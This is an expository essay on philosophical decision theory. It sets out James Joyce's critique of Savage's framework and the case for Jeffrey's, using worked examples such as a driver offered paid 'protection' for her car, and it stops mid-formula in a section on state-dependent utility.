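# Joyce's critique of Savage's decision theory and the move to Jeffrey's framework with causal supposition

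## Savage's model, and a decision it gets wrong

Decision theory studies how a rational agent chooses when she does not know what will come of her choice. Most versions rest on a single rule, that a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible result (a number for how much the agent values it) by the result's probability, and add up the products. The rule leaves open which probability to use. It could be the plain probability that the world is a certain way, or the probability that the world will be that way if the agent performs the act.

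Leonard Savage, an American statistician, used the plain probability in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), still the classic statement of the theory. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who taught at Princeton, let the probability vary with the act in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In a 1999 book, James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued that Savage's theory cannot support the uses others have made of it, and rebuilt the theory of choice on Jeffrey's framework. He notes in the second chapter, *Decision Problems*, that most economists still endorse Savage's picture of a decision, while philosophers tend to favour Jeffrey's.

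### States, consequences and acts

Savage's model consists of states, consequences and acts. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the agent's act, determines what happens. A consequence is what she ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and Savage treats it as nothing more than that assignment. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, suggest thinking of an act as a bet and of its consequences as the payoffs. Their example is a race between three horses, A, B and C, with one state for each possible winner. One bet pays $100 if A wins and nothing otherwise. Another pays $25 if either B or C wins.

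Any function from states to consequences counts as an act in this sense, whether or not anyone could perform it, so it helps to speak of "Savage acts". With three horses and payoffs of $0, $25 or $100 there are 27 of them, though a bookmaker may offer only a handful. Savage wanted the agent to have preferences among all 27. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) gives his reason: an ideally rational agent could compare any two hypothetical decisions, including the many she will never face. (The list includes constant acts, which pay the same whichever horse wins and which bring difficulties of their own.)

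The value of an act A is then

U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A(S)), summed over all the states S.

Here P(S) is the agent's probability for the state S, A(S) is the consequence of A in that state, and u is her utility for that consequence. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Michael Titelbaum gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when your probability for rain is 0.3. Taking it has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, since carrying it is then a slight nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Taking it scores 0 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.7 and leaving it scores −10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = −3, so you take it.

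The same 0.3 correctly appears in both sums, since umbrellas do not affect the weather. Bets do not affect horses either, and Pawitan and Lee point out that Savage's theory applies unchanged to a race that is already over, as long as the bettor has not heard the result.

### What a representation theorem is for

Savage derives a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences, which are easier to identify. Few people could state their probability for rain to one decimal place, let alone their utility for getting wet. But if a bettor prefers a bet that pays $100 if A wins to one that pays $100 if B wins, she evidently thinks A is more likely to win. Enough preferences of this kind will determine her probabilities, and further comparisons between bets with different prizes will determine her utilities.

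To make this rigorous, Savage laid down seven axioms on preference. One requires that the agent can compare any two acts, and that if she prefers act A to act B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Another is the sure-thing principle, under which, if two acts have the same consequence in some state, replacing it in both acts with a different consequence should not change her preference between them. Savage then proved, in his representation theorem, that an agent whose preferences obey all seven axioms ranks acts exactly as if she had a probability function and a utility function and were maximising U. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique once a zero and a unit are fixed, much as with temperature.

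Others had proved theorems of this type before Savage, but he derived probabilities and utilities together. According to Pawitan and Lee, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had assumed the value of money and derived probabilities from betting behaviour, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had assumed probabilities and derived utilities.

Savage meant his theorem to justify maximising expected utility. Joyce (1999), in *Savage's Theory*, explains that Savage regarded his axioms as norms of rationality that one could defend without any prior commitment to expected utility. Anyone who accepts the axioms is then committed to maximising it. Joyce thinks nobody should take a decision theory seriously until it has a theorem of this kind. But such a theorem supports a particular formula for expected utility, applied to a particular way of setting up decisions. If the formula goes wrong for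 some class of decisions, then the set-up or one of the axioms must be at fault there, even if it seemed plausible for bets at the racetrack.

### The parked car

A driver parks on a street where a man offers to "protect" her car for $10. She can pay or refuse. A new windscreen costs $400. We assume for simplicity that each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. The two states are that the windscreen gets broken and that it doesn't.

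| | Smashed | Intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Let p be her probability for "smashed". Under Savage's formula, paying has a value of −410p − 10(1 − p), or −10 − 400p, and refusing has a value of −400p. Refusing therefore comes out $10 better for every value of p from 0 to 1.

This is bad advice on most such streets. Suppose the chance of a smashed windscreen is 0.9 if she refuses and 0.05 if she pays. Then refusing will cost her $360 on average, and paying will cost her $30, made up of $10 for the man and $20 for the remaining risk.

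No choice of p fixes the calculation. Suppose she thinks herself as likely to pay as to refuse. Her overall probability for "smashed" is then 0.475, halfway between 0.9 and 0.05, and Savage's formula gives −200 for paying and −190 for refusing. The averaging assigns the same risk to both options, even though refusing is far more dangerous. Oddly, it also makes her estimate of the risk depend on her guess about what she herself will do.

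Behind the $10 margin lies an old and attractive piece of reasoning, the dominance argument. Refusing is better if the windscreen is going to be smashed (−400 against −410) and better if it is not (0 against −10); it is better in every state, so it is better. Savage's theory guarantees that this reasoning works. Subtract the value of one act from that of another and the result is

U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(S) · [u(A(S)) − u(B(S))].

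If A has the better consequence in every state, every bracket is positive, and so is the total, since probabilities are never negative. The argument depends on factoring P(S) out of each bracket, which is legitimate only if S has the same probability under both acts.

Savage's own illustration, which Pawitan and Lee quote, is a businessman wondering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys. The argument is sound because his purchase will not swing the election. The driver's argument has the same form but fails because her choice affects which column of the table she ends up in. Applying dominance means comparing −400 with −410 and 0 with −10. But her choice is roughly between −400 and −10, since a driver who refuses to pay will probably find her windscreen smashed and one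 who pays will probably find it whole.

The usual textbook example of this fallacy is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. In Titelbaum's version of the table, not studying is better by 2 units if he passes and by 2 units if he fails, so by Savage's formula it is 2 units better overall, whatever his chances of passing.

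Titelbaum says that Savage recognised this limitation and so required the acts and states in a decision problem to be independent of one another. Later treatments such as *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* assume from the start that neither the menu of options nor the decision alters the state of the world. A defender of Savage can therefore say that the driver has misapplied the theory and should redraw her states so that they do not depend on what she does. Whether she can always do this is disputed. But with the two states in the table, which most drivers would think of first, Savage's formula gives her the wrong answer.

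### Jeffrey's remedy

Jeffrey kept the table and changed the weights. In place of the probability of a state he used its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A(S)), summed over all the states S.

P(S | A) is the conditional probability of S given A, defined as the probability that both are true divided by the probability that A is true. Jeffrey called the expected utility calculated with these probabilities the desirability of A. It measures how welcome the news that A is true would be, and it applies to any proposition, including those the agent can't affect. In Titelbaum's example, a fan wonders whether to hope that an injured player will appear in tonight's game.

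For the driver the formula gives

V(pay) = 0.05 × (−410) + 0.95 × (−10) = −30

V(refuse) = 0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × 0 = −360

and she pays. The dominance argument no longer goes through, because the two acts now carry different weights and there is no common factor to take out. It is also possible to say how much dependence it takes to reverse the verdict. Paying beats refusing whenever it lowers the chance of a smashed windscreen by more than 10/400, or two and a half percentage points. A small dependence is enough when the loss is large compared with the fee.

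In Jeffrey's own example, a nation is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow suit. Titelbaum's version gives arming a value of −100 if war comes and 0 if peace holds, and disarming a value of −50 if war comes and 50 if peace holds. Disarming is therefore better by 50 whether or not war comes. But a believer in deterrence thinks war is much less likely between armed rivals, with a probability of, say, 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. These figures assume that deterrence works. Someone who thinks weapons make no difference to the chance of war will give war the same probability under either choice, and for her the expected value of disarming is 50 higher.

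More generally, when P(S | A) equals P(S) for every act A and every state S, Jeffrey's formula reduces to Savage's, and dominance reasoning is valid again.

### Two ways for a state to be independent

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, distinguishes several ideas that "independent" has covered so far. Logical independence requires only that every combination of act and state is possible. The driver's table meets this requirement, since windscreens are sometimes smashed after people pay and sometimes left intact after they refuse, which may be why the table looks fine. The two notions that matter are stronger. Causal independence requires that the agent's choice has no influence on which state obtains. Evidential independence requires that her choice does not change the state's probability, so P(S | A) = P(S).

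Both kinds of independence fail in the driver's case. Paying the $10 protects her windscreen, and a friend who heard that she had refused would expect it to be broken. Causal and evidential dependence usually occur together in ordinary life, but one can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second, but the first toss doesn't affect the second.

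Titelbaum builds a decision on the same pattern. He is at a bar, deciding whether to order a third cocktail. People who order a third tend to have addictive personalities, and such people tend to become smokers, which he badly wants to avoid. He stipulates that his personality is genetic and that the drink will not affect it. Becoming a smoker is worth −99 with the drink and −100 without; not becoming one is worth 1 with the drink and 0 without. So the drink is better by 1 whether or not he becomes a smoker. Yet Jeffrey's formula ranks abstaining higher if the probability that he becomes a smoker is more than one percentage point higher given that he orders the drink than given that he abstains.

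This calculation has the same form as the one that gave the right answer about the car. But paying makes the driver's windscreen safer, whereas abstaining doesn't change the drinker's genes and only spares him bad news about them. Titelbaum concludes that he might as well enjoy the drink, and most readers will probably agree. Both kinds of dependence appear the same way in conditional probabilities, so Jeffrey's formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

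Decision theorists have split into two schools over this difference. Evidential decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximises V, as Jeffrey first proposed. Causal decision theorists hold that only an act's causal influence should count, and their best-known case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes of money. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce sides with the causal school but begins by conceding that the foundations of its theory are "something of a mess". In his view, the causal theory gives the right answers wherever the two schools disagree, but nobody had given it a satisfactory representation theorem. The evidential theory sometimes gave the wrong answers, though it had an excellent representation theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s.

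In his book, Joyce tries to end that predicament by proving one theorem that serves both schools. He writes expected utility in terms of the probability of a state on the supposition that the agent performs the act, and lets the schools differ over what kind of supposition that is. First, though, he argues in his third chapter that modifying Savage's theory will not give causal decision theorists the foundation they lacked, because they had tended to assume that some suitable modification would.

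## Must states be independent of acts? Joyce's objection and the replies

Joyce's objection to Savage extends beyond the windscreen example. He writes that Savage's framework "makes sense only when" the probabilities of the states are independent of what the agent chooses to do. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, quotes this line as an example of a view he finds throughout decision theory, including among economists. His other example is Peter Wakker, whose textbook on prospect theory requires that the decision-maker not influence the events she is uncertain about.

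Savage's defenders can accept all this and say the problem lies in the driver's table. But the requirement that states be independent of acts is surprisingly hard to state in Savage's own terms.

### Why Savage's formalism cannot express the condition

In Savage's model, probabilities attach to sets of states. "The windscreen gets smashed" has a probability because it picks out a set of states, but "she pays" is a function from states to consequences, so it has no probability. Nor is there a probability that she pays and the windscreen gets smashed. Without these two probabilities, P(smashed | pay) is undefined, and there is no way to state evidential independence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that probabilities of states conditional on acts do not exist in Savage's framework.

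Causal independence is no easier to express. To deny it, we would have to say that one state would obtain if she paid and another if she refused, but in Savage's model the same state obtains whatever she does, and the acts differ only in the consequences they assign to it.

Some philosophers think Savage was right to leave out probabilities for acts. Baccelli quotes Wolfgang Spohn, who held in 1977 that no adequate decision model should contain them. The driver's case gives Spohn some support, since it seemed odd that her estimate of the risk should depend on a guess about what she would do. But without probabilities for acts, the model can't show whether the states are independent of the acts, so whoever draws up the table has to make sure that they are.

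### Redrawing the states

Skyrms holds that in a good decision table, the states must lie outside the causal influence of the acts, and a state and an act together must determine the payoff. Given such states, he says, Savage's theory gives the right answers, even in cases like Newcomb's problem that led Jeffrey to revise his own theory.

A standard way to find act-independent states is to let each state specify what every act would lead to. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, traces this method to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who credited it to Jeffrey, and notes that David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker used it in 1987. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. A state can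 then be a complete list of answers. This makes a state a function from acts to consequences, whereas in Savage's model an act is a function from states to consequences.

The driver has two acts, and the windscreen can end up smashed or intact after either, so she has four states.

| State | Probability | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed only if I refuse | 0.85 | −10 | −400 |
| Smashed either way | 0.05 | −410 | −400 |
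| Never smashed | 0.10 | −10 | 0 |
| Smashed only if I pay | 0 | −410 | 0 |

Savage's formula, with the same probabilities in both sums, gives

U(pay) = 0.85 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−410) + 0.10 × (−10) = −30

U(refuse) = 0.85 × (−400) + 0.05 × (−400) + 0.10 × 0 = −360

Jeffrey's formula gave the same figures. Dominance reasoning is still valid but no longer applies, because refusing is $390 worse in the most probable state.

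The risks she started with (0.9 if she refuses, 0.05 if she pays) do not fix all four probabilities. Perhaps she suspects that the man sometimes smashes a windscreen because its owner looked rich enough to pay. Let "smashed only if I pay" have probability x, which can be anything up to 0.05. The other three probabilities, from the top of the table, become 0.85 + x, 0.05 − x and 0.10 − x. The expected utilities are still −30 and −360 because they depend only on the overall risk under each act, so she doesn't need to settle on a value for x.

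Redrawing the states also deals with Titelbaum's drinker. By stipulation, the third cocktail has no effect on whether he becomes a smoker, so the two states in which it would make a difference have probability 0. In the remaining states, "smoker either way" and "non-smoker either way", drinking is better by 1, so Savage's formula recommends the drink, however strongly ordering it suggests an addictive personality. The formula now treats the drinker and the driver differently, as causal decision theorists want. Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, gives conditions under which a decision table yields this causal kind of expected utility, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972.

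Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, turns the recipe into a general method. The modeller lists the basic actions someone could take and the consequences that could follow, then forms every function from actions to consequences. Functions that the agent considers impossible are null, and she can ignore them. If we count the fee as part of the consequence, the driver has four possible consequences and therefore 16 functions. Twelve of these are impossible (for example, she can't refuse and still be $10 poorer), which leaves the four in the table.

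Karni tries the method on Savage's best-known example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer, or throw it away without inspecting it. Savage starts with two states, good and rotten. Karni gets four, because breaking the egg into the bowl has two possible results, breaking it into the saucer has two, and throwing it away always leaves a five-egg omelette. In two of the four states, the egg would turn out good if broken into one container and rotten if broken into the other. A cook who thinks both inspections are infallible will treat those states as null, which leaves Savage's good and rotten. Savage's two states assume that the inspections are infallible, but Karni lets the cook judge whether they are.

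### Defining influence from the states

If the states record what each act would do, one can define causal influence in terms of them. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, do this with Savage's acts, states and consequences, though they take acts as basic rather than defining them as functions. They call a variable unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the agent thinks possible, it has the same value whichever act she chooses. The weather is unresponsive to the decision about the umbrella. The windscreen is responsive to the driver's decision, because in some possible state it would survive if she paid but not if she refused.

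They define causes in a similar way. Suppose a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, the patient may or may not follow the advice, and whether he recovers is responsive to the recommendation. In some states, he would make the same choice about the treatment whatever the doctor recommended. If his recovery never varies with the recommendation in those states, then the recommendation affects his recovery only through the treatment, and taking the treatment is a cause of his recovery relative to the doctor's decision.

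So we can say in Savage's terms that something is causally independent of a choice, which differs from saying that its probability stays fixed. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, you bet on a fair coin. Whether you win depends on whether you bet on heads or tails, but your chance of winning is one half with either bet. They also offer a proof that anything unresponsive to a decision is probabilistically independent of it. The proof assumes that the choice is not evidence about which state obtains, and the drinker is a counterexample to that assumption. His becoming a smoker is unresponsive to the cocktail, but ordering the cocktail makes it more probable that he will become one.

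This theory differs from Savage's in that its acts are not functions, but the difference matters little. Joyce keeps Savage's distinction between acts, states and consequences but treats all three as propositions. If a consequence is just the conjunction of an act and a state, we can translate freely between a model that starts from states and one that starts from acts.

### What the redrawn states cost

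Heckerman and Shachter note that with a acts and c consequences, there may be as many as c^a states to distinguish. Five acts and ten consequences could give up to 100,000. Most people facing a decision will not go through such a list, though this is perhaps not a problem for a theory of ideal rationality.

A more serious difficulty is that Savage's representation theorem requires preferences among all the Savage acts. The driver's four states and four consequences allow 4^4 = 256 acts. One of them leaves her with a whole windscreen and her $10 in the state "smashed either way". Schipper calls such acts incoherent, because they assign a consequence to a state whose description contradicts it. In each state, a coherent act can produce only what paying or refusing would produce, so 2^4 = 16 of the 256 acts are coherent. In Schipper's example, with two options and two consequences, 4 of the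 16 acts are coherent, and every constant act is incoherent.

One could drop the incoherent acts. But Savage derived the agent's probabilities from her preferences, and Schipper points out that preferences over a much smaller set of acts reveal much less about her beliefs. One could instead keep these acts and ask the driver how she would like an intact windscreen in a state where neither of her options leaves it intact. Schipper finds neither approach satisfactory. Redrawing the states therefore saves Savage's formula but weakens his argument for it, which matters to Joyce because he thinks a decision theory needs a representation theorem.

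No one can observe the states either. Karni's example is a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins and will never find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. Similarly, if the driver pays and comes back to an intact windscreen, she will not learn whether the $10 made the difference. A bet on "smashed only if I refuse" could therefore never be paid out, which is awkward for Karni, who wants bets on events to be ones we can settle. (According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what an untaken act would have done.) Heckerman and Shachter are untroubled and report that, in their experience, decision-makers answer limited questions of this kind comfortably. They are probably right for the driver's purposes, because her decision depends only on the two overall risks, which she can estimate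 from what has happened to other cars on the street.

Skyrms acknowledges that finding states outside the agent's influence takes causal judgement. He adds that Jeffrey's framework needs some as well, since we must decide which propositions the agent can make true. Karni's method reduces the need for judgement in drawing up the states, because anyone can list all the functions from acts to consequences. But the agent still needs causal judgement to assign the probabilities. A driver who thinks the man is running a protection racket will give 0.85 to "smashed only if I refuse". One who thinks he is harmless but the street is rough will move most of that probability to "smashed either way". Savage's theory allows either assignment and does not specify how a probability of this kind should relate to the driver's other beliefs.

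I think this is what survives of Joyce's objection once the states are redrawn.

 

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, the fourth chapter of his book, Joyce says that one advantage of Jeffrey's theory is that it can account for the effects of acts on the probabilities of states. The driver can keep the two states she first thought of and include her beliefs about the man explicitly in the calculation, as two different probabilities for "smashed".

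### Modelling the influence

Economists have long studied agents who influence the events their payoffs depend on. They call this moral hazard, and the usual example is a homeowner who becomes careless about fire, or even starts one, because her insurance is so generous. The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni built decision theories that let the agent influence the states and include her influence in the model.

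In Drèze's version, which goes back to 1961, the agent chooses a bet and also takes a hidden action that shifts the odds. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two bets she holds. An agent who cannot influence the state does not care whether the toss comes before or after the state is revealed, but one who can may prefer it before, so that she can act on the result. Drèze therefore weakened the usual axiom of indifference to require only that she never strictly prefer the later toss. This let him show that she values each bet at the highest expected utility she can give it through her choice of action. Karni's agent, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, chooses an action together with a bet, and her probabilities depend on the action.

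Baccelli points out that Drèze and Karni both left Savage's framework. Drèze's bets pay out in lotteries with known odds, so he takes some probabilities for granted. Karni assumes that an observer can see the agent's actions, though an insurer usually can't. Baccelli asks what happens if we stay in Savage's framework and observe only how the agent bets.

He assumes that each hidden action gives the agent a different probability function π over the states. Let Π be the set of all the probability functions she can bring about. The value of a bet f is then

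v(f) = max E_π[u(f)], taken over all π in Π,

where E_π[u(f)] is the expected utility of f calculated with π. In words, she works out the best she could do with each bet and picks the bet with the highest result.

In his example, a manager bets on promotions. E1 is the event that her own employee gets promoted, which she can make as probable as she likes. E3 is the event that someone in a department she has no contact with gets promoted, and she gives it a probability of 1/2. An observer offers her a choice between f and g, then between f′ and g′, with payoffs in dollars.

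| | E3 and E1 | E3, not E1 | E1, not E3 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| g | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| f′ | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| g′ | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

With f she should promote her employee, which gives her an even chance of $50 or $40. With g she does best to withhold the promotion, which gives her an even chance of $50 or $30. So she prefers f. With g′ she withholds the promotion and has an even chance of $50 or $100. With f′, promoting gives her an even chance of $50 or $10, and not promoting gives her an even chance of nothing or $100. So she prefers g′. The only assumption behind these preferences is that she likes more money better than less.

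They violate the sure-thing principle, Savage's second postulate, usually called P2. If E3 does not happen, f and g pay the same, and so do f′ and g′. If E3 happens, f′ pays the same as f, and g′ the same as g. The two choices differ only in what both options pay if E3 does not happen, so by P2 anyone who prefers f to g must prefer f′ to g′.

Yet the manager is behaving sensibly. P2 treats the shared payoffs as irrelevant, but they affect whether she will promote her employee. In the first pair they favour promotion by $10, and in the second they favour withholding it by $90. Baccelli notes that the same reversal occurs even if she lacks full control and can only move the probability of the promotion between 1/4 and 3/4.

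Her behaviour can still be axiomatised. Baccelli notes that his formula mirrors a well-known model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a cautious agent is unsure which probabilities are correct and rates each bet by its minimum expected utility. Shiri Alon and Schmeidler had already axiomatised that model in Savage's framework. One of their axioms expresses a preference for hedging, and Baccelli replaces it with an aversion to hedging. Suppose one bet pays 50, 10, 40 and 20 units of utility in the four columns above, and another pays 0, 60, 20 and 30. The manager can get an expected utility of 45 from either bet, by promoting with one and not with the other. A bet that pays the average of the two in every column is worth only 30 to her, because her influence can do little to raise its expected utility.

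So Savage's framework of states, consequences and bets can describe someone who influences the states, although his own theory, which includes P2, does not fit her. Joyce's claim that the framework makes sense only under independence is too strong if read literally. But Baccelli's result is about what an observer can infer from the manager's bets, and he allows that Joyce and Wakker were mainly concerned with which decisions are rational.

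The model does little to support Savage on that question. Joyce's problem arises from the choice of whether to promote the employee, which is implicit in the instruction to take the maximum rather than being one of the bets. To follow that instruction, the manager must evaluate promoting with one set of probabilities and not promoting with another. Joyce thinks a rational agent should do this, but Savage's formula for U does not allow it.

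The driver's decision would also need a more complicated model, because paying costs her $10, whereas Baccelli assumes that hidden actions cost nothing. He shows that such costs can lead to preferences that violate another of Savage's postulates, P4, under which the event you would rather bet on should not depend on the size of the prizes. Suppose that securing the promotion costs the manager 20, again in units of utility. If a winning bet yields 100 and a losing bet nothing, she would rather bet on her own employee, for a certain 80, than on the stranger, for an expected 50. If a winning bet yields 50 and a losing bet 40, she would rather bet on the stranger. That bet is worth 45, while a bet on her own employee is worth only 40, because she would not secure the promotion at a cost of 20 to gain an extra 10.

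## Constant acts, state-independent utility and small worlds

Savage's theory can also go wrong for people who can't influence the relevant events. Suppose a harbourmaster will hoist a red or a black flag tomorrow morning, and a holidaymaker thinks the two colours equally likely. She can bet on either colour, and the prize is an afternoon boat trip, which is worth 10 to her in sun and 0 in rain. The harbourmaster chooses the flag based on the forecast, so the holidaymaker puts the chance of sun at 0.9 if the flag is red and 0.1 if it is black.

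A bet on red is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 to her, and a bet on black 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. To apply Savage's formula with "red" and "black" as the states, she needs a single utility for the boat trip. Sun and rain are equally likely overall, so the obvious figure is 5. Each bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so according to the formula she should be indifferent between them.

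Her bets affect neither the flag nor the weather, and they are not evidence about either, so act–state independence holds on both readings. But state-independent utility, the assumption that a consequence is worth the same to the agent in every state, fails. A boat trip is worth 9 to her on average under a red flag and 1 under a black one. The manager who could decide her employee's promotion was in the opposite position, since she influenced the states but a dollar was worth the same to her in all of them. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, accordingly treats dependence on states and dependence on acts as two separate dimensions.

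### What constant acts do in Savage's proof

Savage relied on two postulates to secure state-independence. P3 requires that an agent who prefers one consequence to another still prefer it given any event that she thinks has some chance of happening. P4 requires that an agent who would rather bet on one event than another keep that preference whatever the prizes are, as long as the prize for winning is better than the prize for losing. The manager could violate P4 when her influence was costly.

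Both postulates concern constant acts, which Savage uses throughout his proof. He ranks consequences by ranking constant acts: a swim is better than a sandwich if she prefers swimming in every state to having a sandwich in every state. He then compares the probabilities of events by asking which she would rather bet on. Each bet combines two constant acts, such as the swim if she wins and the sandwich if she loses, and P4 guarantees that other prizes would give the same answer. A further postulate, P6, lets him divide the states into pieces as improbable as he likes and so turn these comparisons into numbers. Finally, he assigns a utility to every consequence. Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that this last step assumes every consequence has a constant act that yields it, which Savage never lists as a postulate.

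The holidaymaker violates both P3 and P4. Suppose a cash prize is worth 5 to her in any weather. She prefers the trip to the cash given a red flag (9 against 5), but the cash to the trip given a black flag (5 against 1), which violates P3. She is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when the prize is the cash, but she prefers to bet on red when the prize is the trip, which violates P4. An observer who offered her only boat trips as prizes and applied Savage's definition would wrongly infer that she thinks red more likely.

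One can reply that the postulates are working as intended, since they show that "boat trip" describes her prize too coarsely. Savage himself described consequences more finely for this kind of reason. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) discusses his example of a woman going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. The value of owning the racket depends on whether the picnic is near a tennis court or near water, so Savage did not treat owning it as a consequence. He took the consequences to be things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. In the same way, "a boat trip in the sun" is worth 10 whatever the flag.

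The value of a coarsely described consequence varies with the state, but describing consequences finely enough to prevent this makes many of them impossible in some states. Savage's proof still needs constant acts that yield these consequences in every state. One such act would have to yield a boat trip in the sun even in states where it rains, and another would have to give the picnicker her refreshing swim while she sits on the beach with her racket. Gaifman and Liu note that in Savage's omelette example, some act would have to make a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one.

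The driver's redrawn states raise the same difficulty, since a constant act would have to leave her windscreen intact even in the state "smashed either way". Redrawing the states to make them independent of her acts therefore makes constant acts less plausible. This link is a reconstruction, as Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, objects to constant acts without discussing redrawn states.

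Joyce's own objection is to what Savage must assume to obtain unique probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of any two events X and Y requires a pair of prospects, A and B. A's outcome if X happens must be exactly as desirable as B's outcome if Y happens, and A's outcome if X doesn't happen must be exactly as desirable as B's outcome if Y doesn't happen. Joyce accepts that such prospects sometimes exist, but the theorem requires them for every pair of events, including pairs at opposite ends of the agent's preferences. If X is a quiet weekend and Y is a nuclear war, it is hard to think of a prize that would leave the agent equally well off in both. Savage uses constant acts to supply the missing prospects, and Joyce thinks other theories that deliver unique probabilities use devices just as objectionable. He calls the result "mostly smoke and mirrors".

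*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* raises a similar objection to requiring the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, since one such function assigns nuclear war to the states in which it rains.

### Small worlds

Savage's formula gives the right values for the boat trip if the states settle the weather as well as the flag.

| | Red, sun | Red, rain | Black, sun | Black, rain |
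|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The bets are now worth 4.5 and 0.5. The two-state table was a small world, because it left out something she cared about. In a grand world, the state and her choice would together determine everything she cares about, which may include whether she gets seasick and who else is on the boat. Joyce's second complaint is that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for grand worlds, while people make their decisions in small worlds.

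The word "sure" matters because a small world does not always lead to a mistake. If the harbourmaster had chosen the flag by tossing a coin, the chance of sun would have been 0.5 under either colour, and valuing the trip at 5 would have been harmless. The formula goes wrong when the things left out are more likely in some states than in others. To check for this, the agent has to think about the larger world, which the table was meant to let her ignore.

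Karni sees little difference between grand and small worlds, because on his method a small world starts from shorter lists of actions and consequences. He is right about how the states are constructed, but someone who lists "boat trip" as a consequence without mentioning the weather will get the two-state table and the wrong values.

Jeffrey's formula does not have this problem. In the general form that Joyce uses, the desirability of a proposition X is

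V(X) = Σ P(E | X) · V(X & E), summed over all the members E of a partition,

where a partition is any division of the possibilities into cases exactly one of which is true. Savage attaches a utility to a consequence that could turn up in many states, whereas Jeffrey attaches a desirability to the whole conjunction of act and state. "She bets on red and the flag is red" has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because it takes account of what a red flag indicates about the weather. With red and black as the partition, we get

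V(bet on red) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5

V(bet on black) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The four-part partition gives the same sums as the table. Dividing the possibilities into only sun and rain also gives the same result. If it is sunny, the flag is red with probability 0.9, so a bet on red is worth 9 in sun and 0 in rain, which again averages 4.5.

This is partition invariance, which Joyce thinks any theory of expected utility must satisfy. In chapter 4 of his book, he counts a neat solution to the problem of small worlds among the advantages of Jeffrey's theory, and adds that the theory's representation theorem does not presuppose constant acts.

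One could correct Savage's two-state calculation by giving the boat trip a utility of 9 under a red flag and 1 under a black one. This would give the right answers, and for someone who influences nothing the calculation would be the same as Jeffrey's. But the utilities would depend on the state, and Savage could no longer infer an agent's probabilities from her bets.

### What choices leave open

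P3 and P4 rule out the boat trip example because rain spoils boat trips but not cash, but they don't rule out every kind of state-dependence. Suppose the holidaymaker enjoys nothing in the rain, so that money, dinners and boat trips are all worth their full value to her in sun and 0 otherwise. She then ranks the prizes the same way under either flag, as P3 requires, and would rather bet on red for any prize, as P4 requires. Since each prize is worth nine times as much to her on average under a red flag, Savage's method assigns red a probability of 0.9, even though she still thinks it is 0.5.

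If the observer offers her bets on the weather, she will choose as if she were certain that it will be sunny, because she doesn't care about any prize that she would receive in the rain. Baccelli makes the general point that an observer cannot tell from someone's choices whether a state has probability 0 or all consequences are equally good in it.

The algebra behind this is short. In Savage's formula, a state's probability and the utility of what happens there appear only as a product, so we can raise one and lower the other without changing anyone's choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, writes the substitution as

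p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x),

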